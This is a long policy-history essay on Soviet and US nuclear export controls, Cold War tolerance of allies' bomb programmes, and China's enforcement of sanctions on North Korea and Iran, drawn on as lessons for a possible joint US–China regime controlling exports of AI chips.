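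The Soviet Union attached its own declaration to the 1978 guidelines, calling "full control" of a buyer's nuclear activities a necessary condition for effective safeguards. Poland and Czechoslovakia declared that they would sell only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The Soviet Union had not adopted that rule itself and promised only to keep seeking agreement on it among suppliers.

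The campaign also suited Moscow commercially. By 1977 the Soviet Union, like the United States, was an established supplier. It had reactors running in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria and others on order for Hungary, Poland and Cuba, according to *Soviet Energy Technologies*. Finland had bought them too. Nearly all these customers belonged to the NPT and already accepted full inspections, so a full-scope rule would have cost Moscow few sales. It would have hurt Moscow's competitors more, including West Germany, the country Moscow most wanted to keep from getting the bomb. France was selling to Pakistan and West Germany to Brazil, and neither buyer had joined the NPT. Sarkar (2018), in *Whack-A-Mole*, describes how both sellers pursued commercial and strategic interests through such deals and gave Washington only part of what it wanted.

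The rule then stalled for more than a decade. President Carter's officials cared more about stopping the spread of reprocessing plants, and they moved the discussion into a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, one of those officials, later told Stewart that this had shelved the issue. In April 1978 the Soviets told the British that they wanted the group to continue and to agree on full-scope safeguards, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 21-25 from FCO 66/1098* (2023). But the full group did not meet again until March 1991. By then France had signalled that it was ready to accept the rule. Over the following months, inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme and France announced that it would join the NPT. The suppliers adopted full-scope safeguards in Warsaw in April 1992, 17 years after Canada had pressed for them.

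### Moscow's record as a seller

The Soviet Union was strictest with its allies. Its reactor contracts generally required customers to return their spent fuel and the plutonium in it. A 440-megawatt reactor, the standard Soviet export model, makes very roughly 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the IAEA's threshold for concern is eight kilograms. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russian spent nuclear fuel* notes that the take-back contracts covered Finland, Bulgaria and Slovakia, among others, and that most ran out in the mid-1990s.

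This was an effective form of denial, but Moscow had started it before either suppliers' group existed, as its 1967 offer to Romania shows. Moscow had recently helped China towards a bomb and regretted it. Its strictness with Eastern Europe is therefore evidence of what a great power will do to keep control of its own camp, but only weak evidence of whether it would keep a promise to a rival.

India was a better test, because Moscow had something to gain by cheating. After the 1974 test, Canada stopped nuclear supplies to India and the United States refused to sell it heavy water, which India's reactors needed. The Soviet Union agreed to sell 200 tonnes. American cables in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Heavy Water Supplied by USSR to India* (1976) trace what followed:

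| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| **13 September 1976** | India tells the IAEA about the sale and says that the contract requires safeguards |
| **27 October** | The IAEA sends India a draft safeguards agreement |
| **5 November** | India reports that 40 tonnes have arrived, with no agreement in place |
| **12 November** | The IAEA asks India to keep the heavy water in storage |
| **3 December** | India reports another 15 tonnes |
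| **14 December** | The Soviet ambassador in Vienna admits the deliveries to his American counterpart and blames the IAEA for the delay |
| **29 December** | Washington tells its Moscow embassy to ask for a halt to shipments and a seal on what India already has |

The trigger list exempted only 200 kilograms of deuterium a year, or about one tonne of heavy water. Moscow had therefore shipped 55 times the limit before any inspector had a right to follow the heavy water. The suppliers met in London on 11 and 12 November, days after India reported the first delivery. They mainly discussed a British proposal to make full safeguards a condition of supply, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (2023).

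The Canadian ambassador in Moscow called the deliveries a flagrant violation of the London understandings. He told the Americans that he had heard only "lies and evasions" from Timerbaev, whose history of the treaty is a main source for the Soviet side. An Indian official said that Moscow had cited the London guidelines and insisted, over Indian objections, on a clause against nuclear explosions. American diplomats thought his version "disingenuous at best". They also expected Moscow to point out that the United States had shipped fuel to Euratom countries before their agreement with the IAEA was in force.

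India signed a safeguards agreement for the Soviet heavy water about a year later (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement of 17 November 1977*). Moscow had therefore broken the rules on when safeguards had to be in place, and inspections followed after its competitors protested. They could protest because India had reported each shipment to the IAEA. But Moscow had replaced suppliers who were withholding heavy water because of India's bomb test, and the sale freed India's own heavy water for uninspected reactors.

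Moscow treated India leniently again in 1988, when it agreed to sell two large power reactors with safeguards only on those reactors. The 1992 rule exempted existing contracts, and Russia relied on the exemption. Stewart notes complaints from 1994 that Russian supplies to India violated the group's new commitment.

### After Afghanistan

The Suppliers Group did not meet between 1978 and 1991, except for a working group in mid-1978, so its record cannot show whether cooperation survived the new hostility. The Zangger Committee, which the Soviet Union also belonged to, kept working. In February 1984, three months after Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe, the committee added more detail on centrifuge equipment to its list. It did the same for reprocessing equipment in August 1985, according to the Zangger Committee (2015). Every change required consensus, so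 Moscow could have blocked either one. American and Soviet officials also held regular talks on nonproliferation from the end of 1982.

North Korea was the most important case of this period. Washington had been urging the Soviets to press it to join the NPT, and in 1985 Moscow agreed to supply four power reactors if it did. North Korea joined that December, but the Soviet Union never delivered the reactors, and North Korea put off its safeguards agreement until 1992. Meanwhile it ran a small reactor of its own that produced the plutonium for its weapons programme. That reactor followed a British design that was already public, so no trigger list could have kept it from the North Koreans. The Soviets had used a sale to get a client into the treaty, which was as much as their Western rivals could have asked, but this did not stop the weapons programme.

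Soviet nuclear exports to Libya went somewhat better. Libya ratified the NPT in 1975, as Moscow was agreeing to supply a ten-megawatt research reactor near Tripoli. The reactor started in 1981 under IAEA safeguards. The two governments also discussed full-sized power reactors, which the Soviets never built. In 2004 the IAEA found that Libyan scientists had secretly used the research reactor in the 1980s to make a tiny amount of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. Moscow kept to the agreed conditions, but it was incautious to sell Muammar Gaddafi a reactor that ran on highly enriched, bomb-usable fuel.

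Cooperation was much weaker on intelligence and on ordinary industrial goods. The trigger list covered items made specially for nuclear use, so Pakistan bought much of its centrifuge plant as general industrial equipment, including inverters, which control the power supply to electric motors and are common in factories. Stewart found that British officials knew about this by 1976. From 1978 they asked Washington and other allied governments to block the sales. They did not ask Moscow, although they thought it could make inverters and was generally tough on proliferation, because they feared giving it a "temptation to exploit the situation for political reasons". The suppliers did not agree on a common list of such dual-use goods until 1992.

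The superpowers' cooperation outlasted détente, at least in forms that demanded little of Moscow, such as updating a technical list or attaching a condition to a reactor sale. Britain would not trust Moscow with an active proliferation case, and there is no way to know whether the Soviets would have helped.

### A trigger list for AI chips

Several features of the two groups made it easier for enemies to take part. The suppliers were few and could speak frankly in private. Nobody could outvote a superpower, and each government carried out the rules under its own law. The suppliers also listed goods and named no countries. Washington's first proposal had included stricter conditions for unstable regions, which the French called "dangerous ground", but the final guidelines only ask suppliers to consult on sensitive cases. Moscow could therefore accept the list without agreeing that any of its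 friends was dangerous.

A chip list on the same pattern might look like this:

| | Nuclear guidelines of 1978 | Possible chip version |
|---|---|---|
| **Goods on the list** | Nuclear material, reactors, equipment for fuel plants | Data-centre AI chips above a stated performance |
| **Exemption** | Small yearly amounts for each country | A few hundred H100-equivalents a year for each buyer |
| **Buyer's promise** | No nuclear explosives | No transfers to non-state groups, and notice of any very large training run |
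| **Inspection** | The IAEA visits sites and checks the accounts | Location checks on chips, with visits to large data centres |
| **Special restraint** | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Machines for making advanced chips |
| **Resale** | On the same conditions | On the same conditions, with remote rental counting as resale |
| **Suspected breach** | Suppliers consult and do not undercut each other | The same |

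This arrangement would be mild compared with the AI proposals. Most countries could still buy as many chips as they wanted if they accepted the conditions, which would answer some of India's and Pakistan's complaints. The exemption would have to be small enough to keep the controls meaningful but large enough to allow ordinary business. The November 2026 US rule on remote access starts at about 760 H100-equivalents, which suggests the right order of magnitude.

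Inspection is the hardest part of the nuclear model to copy. Exports on the nuclear list trigger inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was founded in 1957, before the list was written. A chip list could not trigger inspections until governments created an inspectorate like the one Belfield proposes. The list would also need more frequent updates than the nuclear one. The Zangger Committee revised its technical annex ten times in the 40 years to 2014, whereas chipmakers release a better generation every year or two. If every revision needed consensus, either power could block updates by doing nothing. The suppliers could avoid this by agreeing in advance that the performance threshold moves each year with the best chips on sale.

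Joint controls on AI compute would also need Taiwan's cooperation, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but Beijing would not accept it as an equal member. The nuclear suppliers' practice of declaring their commitments in separate national letters might help here, since Taiwan could declare that it was following the same rules without joining a group.

China would be in a different position from the Soviet Union of 1975. Both superpowers had working nuclear export industries when they joined, and Moscow's customers were mostly captive. China is short of advanced chips, and export limits would constrain it just as it hoped to find buyers abroad. It also objects to closed clubs and discrimination, much as France did. France joined the London talks only after Kissinger promised to leave its existing contracts alone, and China would probably ask for something similar.

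## How the superpowers treated the nuclear programmes of friendly states

Washington and Moscow could easily set strict terms on nuclear sales to countries that mattered little to them. It was harder to be strict with friendly states, because a superpower that pressed a friend too hard might lose it to the other side. Each of the six countries below had a patron that knew or suspected it was pursuing nuclear weapons.

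| Country | Patron | What the patron wanted more | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Israel** | United States | A strong partner against Soviet clients in the Middle East | Weapons it has never declared |
| **Pakistan** | United States | A supply route to the Afghan resistance | Weapons, tested in 1998 |
| **South Korea** | United States | No competing aim | Gave up its reprocessing plant |
| **Taiwan** | United States | No competing aim, since a bomb might have provoked China | Shut its reactor in 1988 |
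| **India** | Soviet Union | A counterweight to China | Weapons, tested openly in 1998 |
| **North Korea** | Soviet Union | Military access, then trade with South Korea | Joined the NPT in 1985, tested a weapon in 2006 |

### Israel and the Nixon–Meir understanding

In late 1968 the United States agreed to sell Israel fifty F-4 Phantom jets. Paul Warnke, the Pentagon official who negotiated the sale, tried and failed to make Israel sign the NPT in return. Israel had promised since 1965 not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, so Warnke asked its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what the word meant. Rabin thought a country introduced a weapon by testing or announcing it, while Warnke thought having all the parts was enough. President Johnson told Warnke to drop the subject, and each government kept its own definition.

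In February 1969 Paul Warnke of the Defense Department warned the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, that Israel had the bomb or was very close to it (Burr and Cohen, *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969*, 2014, a collection of declassified papers). Officials across the government agreed that Israel should sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stop its programme. The Pentagon wanted to put pressure on Israel at once, while the State Department preferred to start with persuasion. Laird's deputy, David Packard, wrote in July that a failure to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy" with it. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, came to think secrecy might be enough, because "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon refused to withhold the jets from Israel, which left Washington without leverage.

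Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone on 26 September 1969. Neither country's archives seem to hold a record of what they agreed, so historians infer it from what followed. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of that conversation, Israel had no intention of signing the NPT. The White House then ended the yearly American visits to Israel's reactor at Dimona without telling lower-level officials. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced of it, according to the National Security Archive.

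The files also do not contain Nixon's reasons. Nuti, in Maddux and Macdonald's review forum, points to renewed Soviet activity in the Middle East, which made a quarrel with Israel unattractive. Moscow could have retaliated by helping Egypt get a bomb, but Egypt reportedly asked for one in the 1960s and the Soviets refused. At least in this case, then, one superpower's exception for a friend did not lead the other to abandon its restraint.

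### Pakistan during the Afghan war

American law was stricter by the time Pakistan's programme came to light. The Symington amendment of 1976 barred aid to countries outside the NPT that began enriching uranium for weapons, and in 1979 the Carter administration suspended aid to Pakistan after discovering its enrichment plant at Kahuta. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December. Within weeks, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, was planning to restate the nuclear policy to Pakistan but urge its leaders to leave the problem "for solution later" (Brzezinski 1980, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*).

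Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the change to the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping in Beijing in January 1980. Brown said Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear explosives programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being", according to the State Department's record. Deng called this "a very good approach". He thought the programme a waste of money, but said Pakistan had its reasons, because India had exploded a device and the world had hardly complained. He also hoped the Americans would stop mentioning the subject. American intelligence later concluded that China had given Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s. This conversation is the closest Cold War parallel to a US–Chinese understanding about a third country's technology, and in it the two governments agreed that other things mattered more than stopping Pakistan's programme.

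In 1981 Congress gave Pakistan a five-year waiver. The aid law, *22 USC 2375*, describes the purpose of the military help as dealing with the Soviet presence in Afghanistan. President Reagan set his own limits when he met Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, in December 1982. Pakistan was not to assemble or test a device, pass on the technology, violate safeguards or reprocess fuel outside them, according to the National Security Archive. Zia later accepted a five percent ceiling on enrichment. Reagan's envoy Vernon Walters wrote that if Zia knew about the programme he was denying, he was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met", Dawn reported.

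In July 1987 American agents arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy beryllium and a special steel for centrifuges. The Solarz amendment, passed two years earlier, required Washington to cut off aid to any government whose agents illegally bought bomb materials in the United States. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes the argument inside the government. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the arms control agency, wanted to enforce the law. The State Department feared that doing so would weaken Reagan in his talks with Moscow about Afghanistan.

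A few weeks later Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Zia that Pakistan had enriched uranium above 90 percent, far past the agreed ceiling. Zia laughed this off and said the Americans would have to accept his word. Armacost also mentioned that the department had alerted Pakistan beforehand to an urgent procurement problem. One of Pervez's associates had slipped out of the country just before the arrests, but the released papers do not show exactly what the alerts contained. A court convicted Pervez, and Reagan continued the aid on national security grounds.

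The fear of losing Pakistan was reasonable. In 1986 British and Australian diplomats predicted that Pakistan would seek its own settlement over Afghanistan if the Americans stopped paying. Congressman James Leach thought the law's penalty was so large that a presidential waiver was almost inevitable, and suggested cutting only part of the aid instead. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989, and Washington banned aid to Pakistan the next year. American officials had known for years that Pakistan was moving towards a bomb, so the end of the war probably explains the timing of the ban better than any new discovery.

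### How Washington stopped South Korea and Taiwan

Washington was far less patient with South Korea. When Seoul tried to buy a French reprocessing plant in the mid-1970s, American officials first offered it a share in a multinational one. According to Gheorghe, they dropped the idea when they realised that Seoul could use the offer to bargain with France. South Korea gave up the plant after American officials turned France and Canada against the sales and threatened to end all nuclear trade and refuse financing for the reactors Seoul had already ordered from the United States.

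Taiwan started a nuclear weapons programme after China's 1964 test and bought a Canadian research reactor similar to the one that made India's plutonium. In 1977 American officials made Taiwan stop its reprocessing work, but Taiwan continued some research in secret. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of the institute doing the research, was a CIA informant. He left for the United States in January 1988, and Washington soon forced Taiwan to shut the reactor permanently.

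Both governments relied on the United States for protection and reactor fuel, and neither could plausibly turn to Moscow instead. Their bombs would also have served no larger American purpose, and a Taiwanese bomb might even have given Beijing a reason to attack. These successes show how much pressure a patron can apply to a dependent friend, but they are weak evidence that it will put nonproliferation ahead of a friend it needs.

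### Moscow, India and North Korea

Soviet policy towards India changed with Moscow's other priorities. In 1967 and 1968 Indian criticism of the NPT irritated Soviet officials, who feared that West Germany would copy it. That worry had gone by the time of India's 1974 test, which Moscow did not criticise. Moscow had also signed a friendship treaty with India in 1971 and valued it as a counterweight to China. Two years after the test, Moscow sold India heavy water.

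After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan soured relations with Pakistan, Moscow was willing to tolerate even an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear sites, according to research by Balazs Szalontai that Nuti cites in Maddux and Macdonald. The Soviet Union backed India and the United States backed Pakistan. Each found reasons to tolerate its friend's nuclear programme, and both India and Pakistan now have nuclear weapons.

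Soviet treatment of North Korea was more mixed. Moscow had given it a research reactor in the 1960s and trained its scientists. In 1985 Moscow used the promise of power reactors to bring it into the NPT, while also supplying it with fighter aircraft in return for military access to North Korean airspace and ports.

By the time North Korea accepted inspections in 1992, Moscow had lost most of its influence there. A KGB report of February 1990, later published in the Russian press, claimed that North Korea had completed a nuclear device, which was probably premature. That September the Soviet Union told North Korea that it would recognise South Korea, which was offering large loans. North Korea replied that it would have to provide for itself the weapons it had relied on the alliance to supply. A superpower can ask an ally to go without nuclear weapons partly because it offers protection, and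 Moscow was withdrawing its protection just as North Korea's weapons programme was becoming serious.

### The Kalahari test site

In 1977 the Soviet Union asked the United States to restrain South Africa, a partner of the West that had no relations with Moscow. This is the best example of one superpower asking the other to restrain a country in the other's camp.

In early August 1977, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that South Africa had built a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. Brezhnev asked for "energetic efforts" to stop it, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). Soviet diplomats took the same warning to Britain, France and West Germany. American satellites found a testing tower at the site a few days later, according to the NZPA press agency report *S.A. action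 eases East-West strain* (August 1977).

The State Department had a plan by 13 August. Farley (1977), in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, proposed that Washington and Paris, which supplied most of South Africa's power reactor programme, ask to inspect the site. If South Africa refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation with it. Farley was prepared to accept a quieter outcome, in which South Africa dismantled the site without admitting its purpose, accepted full safeguards and joined the NPT. He also suggested that an emergency meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group might be useful. The department also planned to ask Moscow to refrain for a week from any action that might interfere.

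Britain, France and West Germany joined the pressure. American officials told reporters that Moscow did not take part because it had no relations with South Africa. On 22 August Warren Christopher, the acting secretary of state, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that South Africa had promised that it had no nuclear explosives, did not intend to develop any and would not test any. Dobrynin called this a first step in the right direction, according to the *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in Moscow.

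The Soviets both wrote privately and denounced the West in public, although the White House praised Brezhnev for doing only the first. After the private warnings, the Soviet news agency TASS accused the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa develop a bomb, as the State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977) describes. The accusation did not derail the cooperation and may even have helped, since Western governments wanted South African promises to show to an anti-apartheid conference that opened in Lagos on 22 August.

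South Africa did not carry out the test, but its scientists had planned to try out the device without enriched uranium because they had not yet made enough for a bomb. Carter mainly wanted to prevent a test and was ready to accept a cover story. According to *Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew* (Pierce, 2023), he wrote "Let them save face" on a memo. His national security adviser thought it was too much to ask South Africa to dismantle the site. American intelligence judged that year that South Africa's bomb could only be delayed, and Richelson notes in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* that this proved correct. South Africa built six bombs in the 1980s and later destroyed them.

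Joint action against South Africa's nuclear programme in 1977 worked quickly because both superpowers wanted the same thing and neither had to give up much. Moscow lost nothing by warning Washington about a government it opposed, and Washington was already trying to distance itself from apartheid. Reagan would have learned little from a similar Soviet warning about Pakistan ten years later, because he already knew most of what it could have contained.

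### From preventing bombs to hiding them

Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, argue that the United States first tried to prevent Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons and, when that failed, got each of them to agree not to test or declare one. They count this as part of nonproliferation policy, because an open test could have pushed neighbours into building bombs and damaged the credibility of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their argument contradicts the usual account, in which Washington gave up when the country building a bomb was a valuable friend.

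The outcomes give some support to the view that these deals kept friendly states from openly testing or declaring their weapons. Israel has never openly tested a weapon, South Africa revealed its bombs only after dismantling them, and Pakistan tested only after India did in 1998. But Israel and South Africa had their own reasons for silence, since an announcement would have alarmed their neighbours and isolated them further. A reviewer of Rabinowitz's book on the same deals, *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, describes them less generously, as Washington ignoring the weapons programmes as long as nobody tested.

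Several scholars in Maddux and Macdonald's forum think the article makes American policy look too consistent. Nuti prefers the book, which shows how presidents differed. Carter was reluctant to make exceptions, while Nixon and Reagan cared much less about the treaty and made deals more easily. Macdonald accepts that Washington tried harder than people had thought, but suspects that it would have gone further if the countries had been less useful to it, perhaps by withholding jets from Israel. Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the IAEA, warns that people tend to exaggerate this consistency when it is politically convenient. For example, the Johnson administration claimed that every American government since 1945 had opposed the spread of the bomb, and left out Atoms for Peace.

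Pakistan's record supports the critics. In 1979 Washington cut off aid because Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. By 1982 Reagan was demanding that Zia not assemble or test a device, and in 1987 Washington continued aid although Pakistan had enriched uranium to bomb grade. Washington kept a limit in place throughout, as Rabinowitz and Miller say, but relaxed it each time Pakistan's programme advanced. Such a limit would do little to reassure a rival.

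Countries that do not get exceptions also see them differently. In an H-Diplo/ISSF forum, Sarkar notes that the Chinese and Indian tests frightened American officials in a way that British, French and Israeli weapons never did, and asks whether a division between rich and poor countries was part of the reason.

### Which partners might get AI compute anyway

To deny compute jointly, the United States and China would have to agree on whom to refuse, and each already has partners it would be reluctant to cut off.

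| Partner | Recent deals and ties | Why its patron might exempt it |
|---|---|---|
| **Emirates and Saudi Arabia** (Washington) | In November 2025 Washington let one company in each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips; the Emirates have needed no licence since July 2026 | Investment, help against Iran, and keeping Chinese suppliers out |
| **Israel** (Washington) | Joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply group, in December 2025 | Military partnership |
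| **India** (Washington) | Joined Pax Silica and agreed to more trade in AI chips in February 2026 | A counterweight to China |
| **Pakistan** (Beijing) | Helped to found China's AI cooperation organisation in 2026 | A counterweight to India |
| **Russia** (Beijing) | Putin ordered closer AI cooperation with China in January 2025; signed the organisation's agreement in 2026 | A partner against Washington |
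| **Iran** (Beijing) | Signed the same agreement in July 2026 | Oil, and influence in the Gulf |

The Gulf approvals were large. Even if each chip counted as only one H100, one company's allowance would be about 46 times the computing power for Chinese customers that triggers Washington's November 2026 licence rule. Washington attached security and reporting conditions. The Emirati company G42 had earlier agreed to remove Chinese equipment so it could work with Microsoft. This resembles the pressure on South Korea, because the United States controls something the buyer cannot easily get elsewhere.

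That control may not last. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was offering small numbers of its AI chips to buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. As Chinese supply grows, Gulf governments will be better able to tell Washington that they have alternatives, as Pakistan's friends did in 1986. Whether China would refuse chips to Iran or Russia once it had enough to sell is untested.

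If the United States and China each exempted their friends, the list of parties denied AI compute would be much shorter. It would cover mainly terrorists and criminals, who have no powerful state to defend them, and few of the governments that Americans usually call rogue. Washington would be unlikely to accept a regime that let Russia and Iran buy compute freely, and Beijing could object that India and Israel develop military AI.

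A friendly state exempted from controls can also become a supplier. Reagan told Zia not to pass on nuclear weapons technology, yet by the end of the 1980s A. Q. Khan's network was selling centrifuge technology to Iran, with Dubai as its main trading hub. Chips can spread in a similar way. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped Russia more than a thousand servers, many of them containing Nvidia's best chips. Each power would therefore have good reason to worry less about the other supplying chips to its friends than about those friends reselling them. Limits on resale might be easier to agree on than a common list of enemies.

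The agreements under which friendly states kept their nuclear weapons undeclared depended on those states not testing them, which other countries could check because a nuclear test shakes the ground. A large training run is much harder for outsiders to detect, but anyone can see when a model's weights are published, and publication is also the step that helps third parties most. Washington could let the Emirates have chips while asking them not to release the weights of their strongest models, and Beijing could ask the same of a partner. Emirati institutions already publish open models, so they would be giving something up, and China would be giving up more because most of its models are open.

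Brezhnev's letter suggests a use for the AI incident channel that the United States and China set up in September 2026. If Chinese intelligence noticed American chips leaking from a Gulf data centre to a terrorist group, it could tell Washington quietly, and Washington could act without public embarrassment. The message would be more likely to work if the patron had a penalty it was willing to use. Nixon lost his leverage over Israel when he chose to deliver the jets, and Reagan had to choose between full aid and none. Chips become outdated within a few years, so a friendly state that wants to keep up must keep ordering them. Its patron could therefore cut the next delivery by a quarter without ending the relationship.

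## How China has enforced UN sanctions on North Korea and Iran

No one has tested whether China would refuse AI chips to a friendly country, but it has promised to withhold other goods. Between 2006 and 2017, it voted with the United States for fourteen rounds of UN sanctions, ten on North Korea and four on Iran, which is the closest the two countries have come to jointly denying goods to others. China enforced the trade bans on North Korea strictly for about a year and loosely after that. In 2025, it refused to recognise the return of the sanctions on Iran.

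### Ten votes on North Korea

North Korea does most of its trade with China, its treaty ally. The UN Security Council's ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea all passed unanimously, with China's vote, usually within weeks or months of a nuclear or missile test. Two, in January 2013 and June 2017, mostly added names to a blacklist, and the other eight changed what North Korea could trade.

| Resolution | What prompted it | Main new restrictions |
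|---|---|---|
| **1718** (October 2006) | First nuclear test | Heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, luxury goods |
| **1874** (June 2009) | Second test | Nearly all arms exports; a Panel of Experts to report on violations |
| **2094** (March 2013) | Third test | Banking services and cash that could fund the weapons |
| **2270** (March 2016) | Fourth test | Coal and iron exports, with an exemption for "livelihood" trade |
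| **2321** (November 2016) | Fifth test | A yearly cap on coal exports |
| **2371** (August 2017) | Long-range missile tests | All exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| **2375** (September 2017) | Sixth test | Textile exports, new work permits, a cap on refined fuel |
| **2397** (December 2017) | Another long-range missile | A lower fuel cap; imports of machinery and electronics; all workers abroad to go home by December 2019 |

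China used its votes to soften the resolutions. In 2016 it insisted on the livelihood exemption, which was wide enough to let most of the coal trade continue. In September 2017 Washington wanted a complete oil embargo, but China and Russia would not accept one. The Council capped refined fuel shipments and let crude oil shipments continue at about the rate China was already supplying.

Coal was North Korea's biggest export. China bought about 22.5 million tonnes in 2016, for roughly $1.2 billion. The first hard UN limit on these exports applied that December, and China imported about twice the amount allowed for the month. In February 2017 China went further than the Security Council required and suspended coal imports from North Korea for the rest of the year, though it let in a last 1.6 million tonnes in August. The imports recorded by Chinese customs then fell steeply.

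| Year | Chinese imports from North Korea | Chinese exports to North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| **2016** | $2.6 billion | $3.2 billion |
| **2017** | $1.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
| **2018** | $0.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| **2019** | $0.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| **2020** (border closed by the pandemic) | $0.05 billion | $0.5 billion |
| **2024** | $0.35 billion | $1.8 billion |

China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by more than 90 percent in two years and have stayed low. Few people in 2016 expected Beijing to impose such a large loss on an ally. But the customs figures exclude smuggled goods.

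### What the Panel of Experts found

The Panel had eight members, one from each permanent member of the Security Council and three from other countries. It could ask governments, including those it was investigating, for information but could not compel them to answer. In 2011 China blocked publication of a report that described North Korea and Iran exchanging missile technology through a third country, which diplomats identified as China.

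The Panel's later reports described a steady trade at sea. By one government's estimate, North Korea exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal, worth about $370 million, in the first eight months of 2019. Most of it was transferred from North Korean ships to Chinese barges, which took it to ports around the Yangtze and Hangzhou Bay. At that rate, full-year exports would be about 5.5 million tonnes, a quarter of what China bought in 2016, so the ban removed most of the trade even though it was widely evaded.

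Resolution 2397 limits North Korea's imports of refined petroleum products to 500,000 barrels a year. The Panel's last report, in March 2024, described tanker deliveries of more than 1.5 million barrels in under nine months of 2023. In 2018 and again in 2019, the United States asked the Council's sanctions committee to declare the yearly limit reached, which would have obliged every country to stop deliveries. China and Russia held up both requests, saying they needed more evidence.

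The Panel reported in 2018 that more than 30 representatives of North Korean banks were working abroad, some of them in China, although the resolutions required governments to expel them.

By then China was also trying to loosen the sanctions through diplomacy. In December 2019 it joined Russia in proposing to lift the bans on North Korean seafood and textile exports and the requirement that countries send North Korean workers home. In May 2022 the two countries vetoed new sanctions after a run of North Korean missile tests, the first open split in the Security Council over punishing North Korea since 2006.

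Russia ended the Panel on 28 March 2024 by vetoing its renewal. Thirteen members voted to keep it, and China abstained. Russia had the clearer motive, because it was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. The Panel's last report, about 600 pages long, confirmed several Russian violations, according to Kenyon (2026), in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*. China's envoy supported Russia's demand for an end date to the sanctions. Because Russia's veto was enough to end the Panel, China's abstention is weak evidence of what it would have done if its own vote had been decisive.

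### Monitoring without China

Eleven governments, the United States and ten allies, set up a replacement in October 2024, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its third report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), came out in September 2026. The Security Council required every country to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019, because Pyongyang takes 80 to 90 percent of their wages. The team estimates that:

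- between 20,000 and 70,000 North Koreans still work in China, more than in any other country;
- China sent home 10,000 to 20,000 of them between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new workers arrived in the year to January 2026;
- another 15,000 to 30,000 work in Russia, some of them making military drones;
- workers abroad earned the government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025.

The upper estimate for China is three and a half times the lower one. The team relies on information from its members' governments and public sources, and it has no Chinese member to challenge its draft or get answers from Beijing. It did notify 35 countries before publishing, and it printed replies that contained new information. The old Panel also struggled to get answers, but Beijing found it harder to dismiss because it included a Chinese expert and reported to the Security Council.

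North Korea rejects the new monitoring team, calling it a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*). In October the eleven governments and the European Union restated their support for enforcing the sanctions, and North Korea replied that pressure would not affect its nuclear status, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

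North Korea's banned coal and mineral exports also seem to have rebounded, carried by a shipping network that runs through China and Russia. A human rights group in Seoul and the British research group Data Desk reported this in June 2026, and AsiaOne covered their findings in *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). It is hard to tell how much of the rebound the Panel's closure caused, because evasion was already common while the Panel was working.

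### Iran, from the 2006 sanctions to the 2015 deal

China also voted for all four sanctions resolutions on Iran, in 2006, 2007, 2008 and 2010. They banned trade in nuclear and missile goods, froze the assets of people and companies in the programmes, and restricted arms sales. Resolution 1929, the last and toughest, passed in June 2010 with Brazil and Turkey opposed. Beijing made sure that none of the four banned the purchase of Iranian oil, so its later oil trade with Iran violated American sanctions but not the UN resolutions it had voted for.

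The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is the best example of China and the United States working together on a third country's nuclear programme. Iran accepted intrusive inspections and limits on enrichment, and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. The two countries led the group that was to redesign Iran's Arak reactor so that it would produce far less plutonium. China was willing to do detailed technical work to keep Iran from getting the bomb, on terms that Iran had accepted and that opened its economy to Chinese companies.

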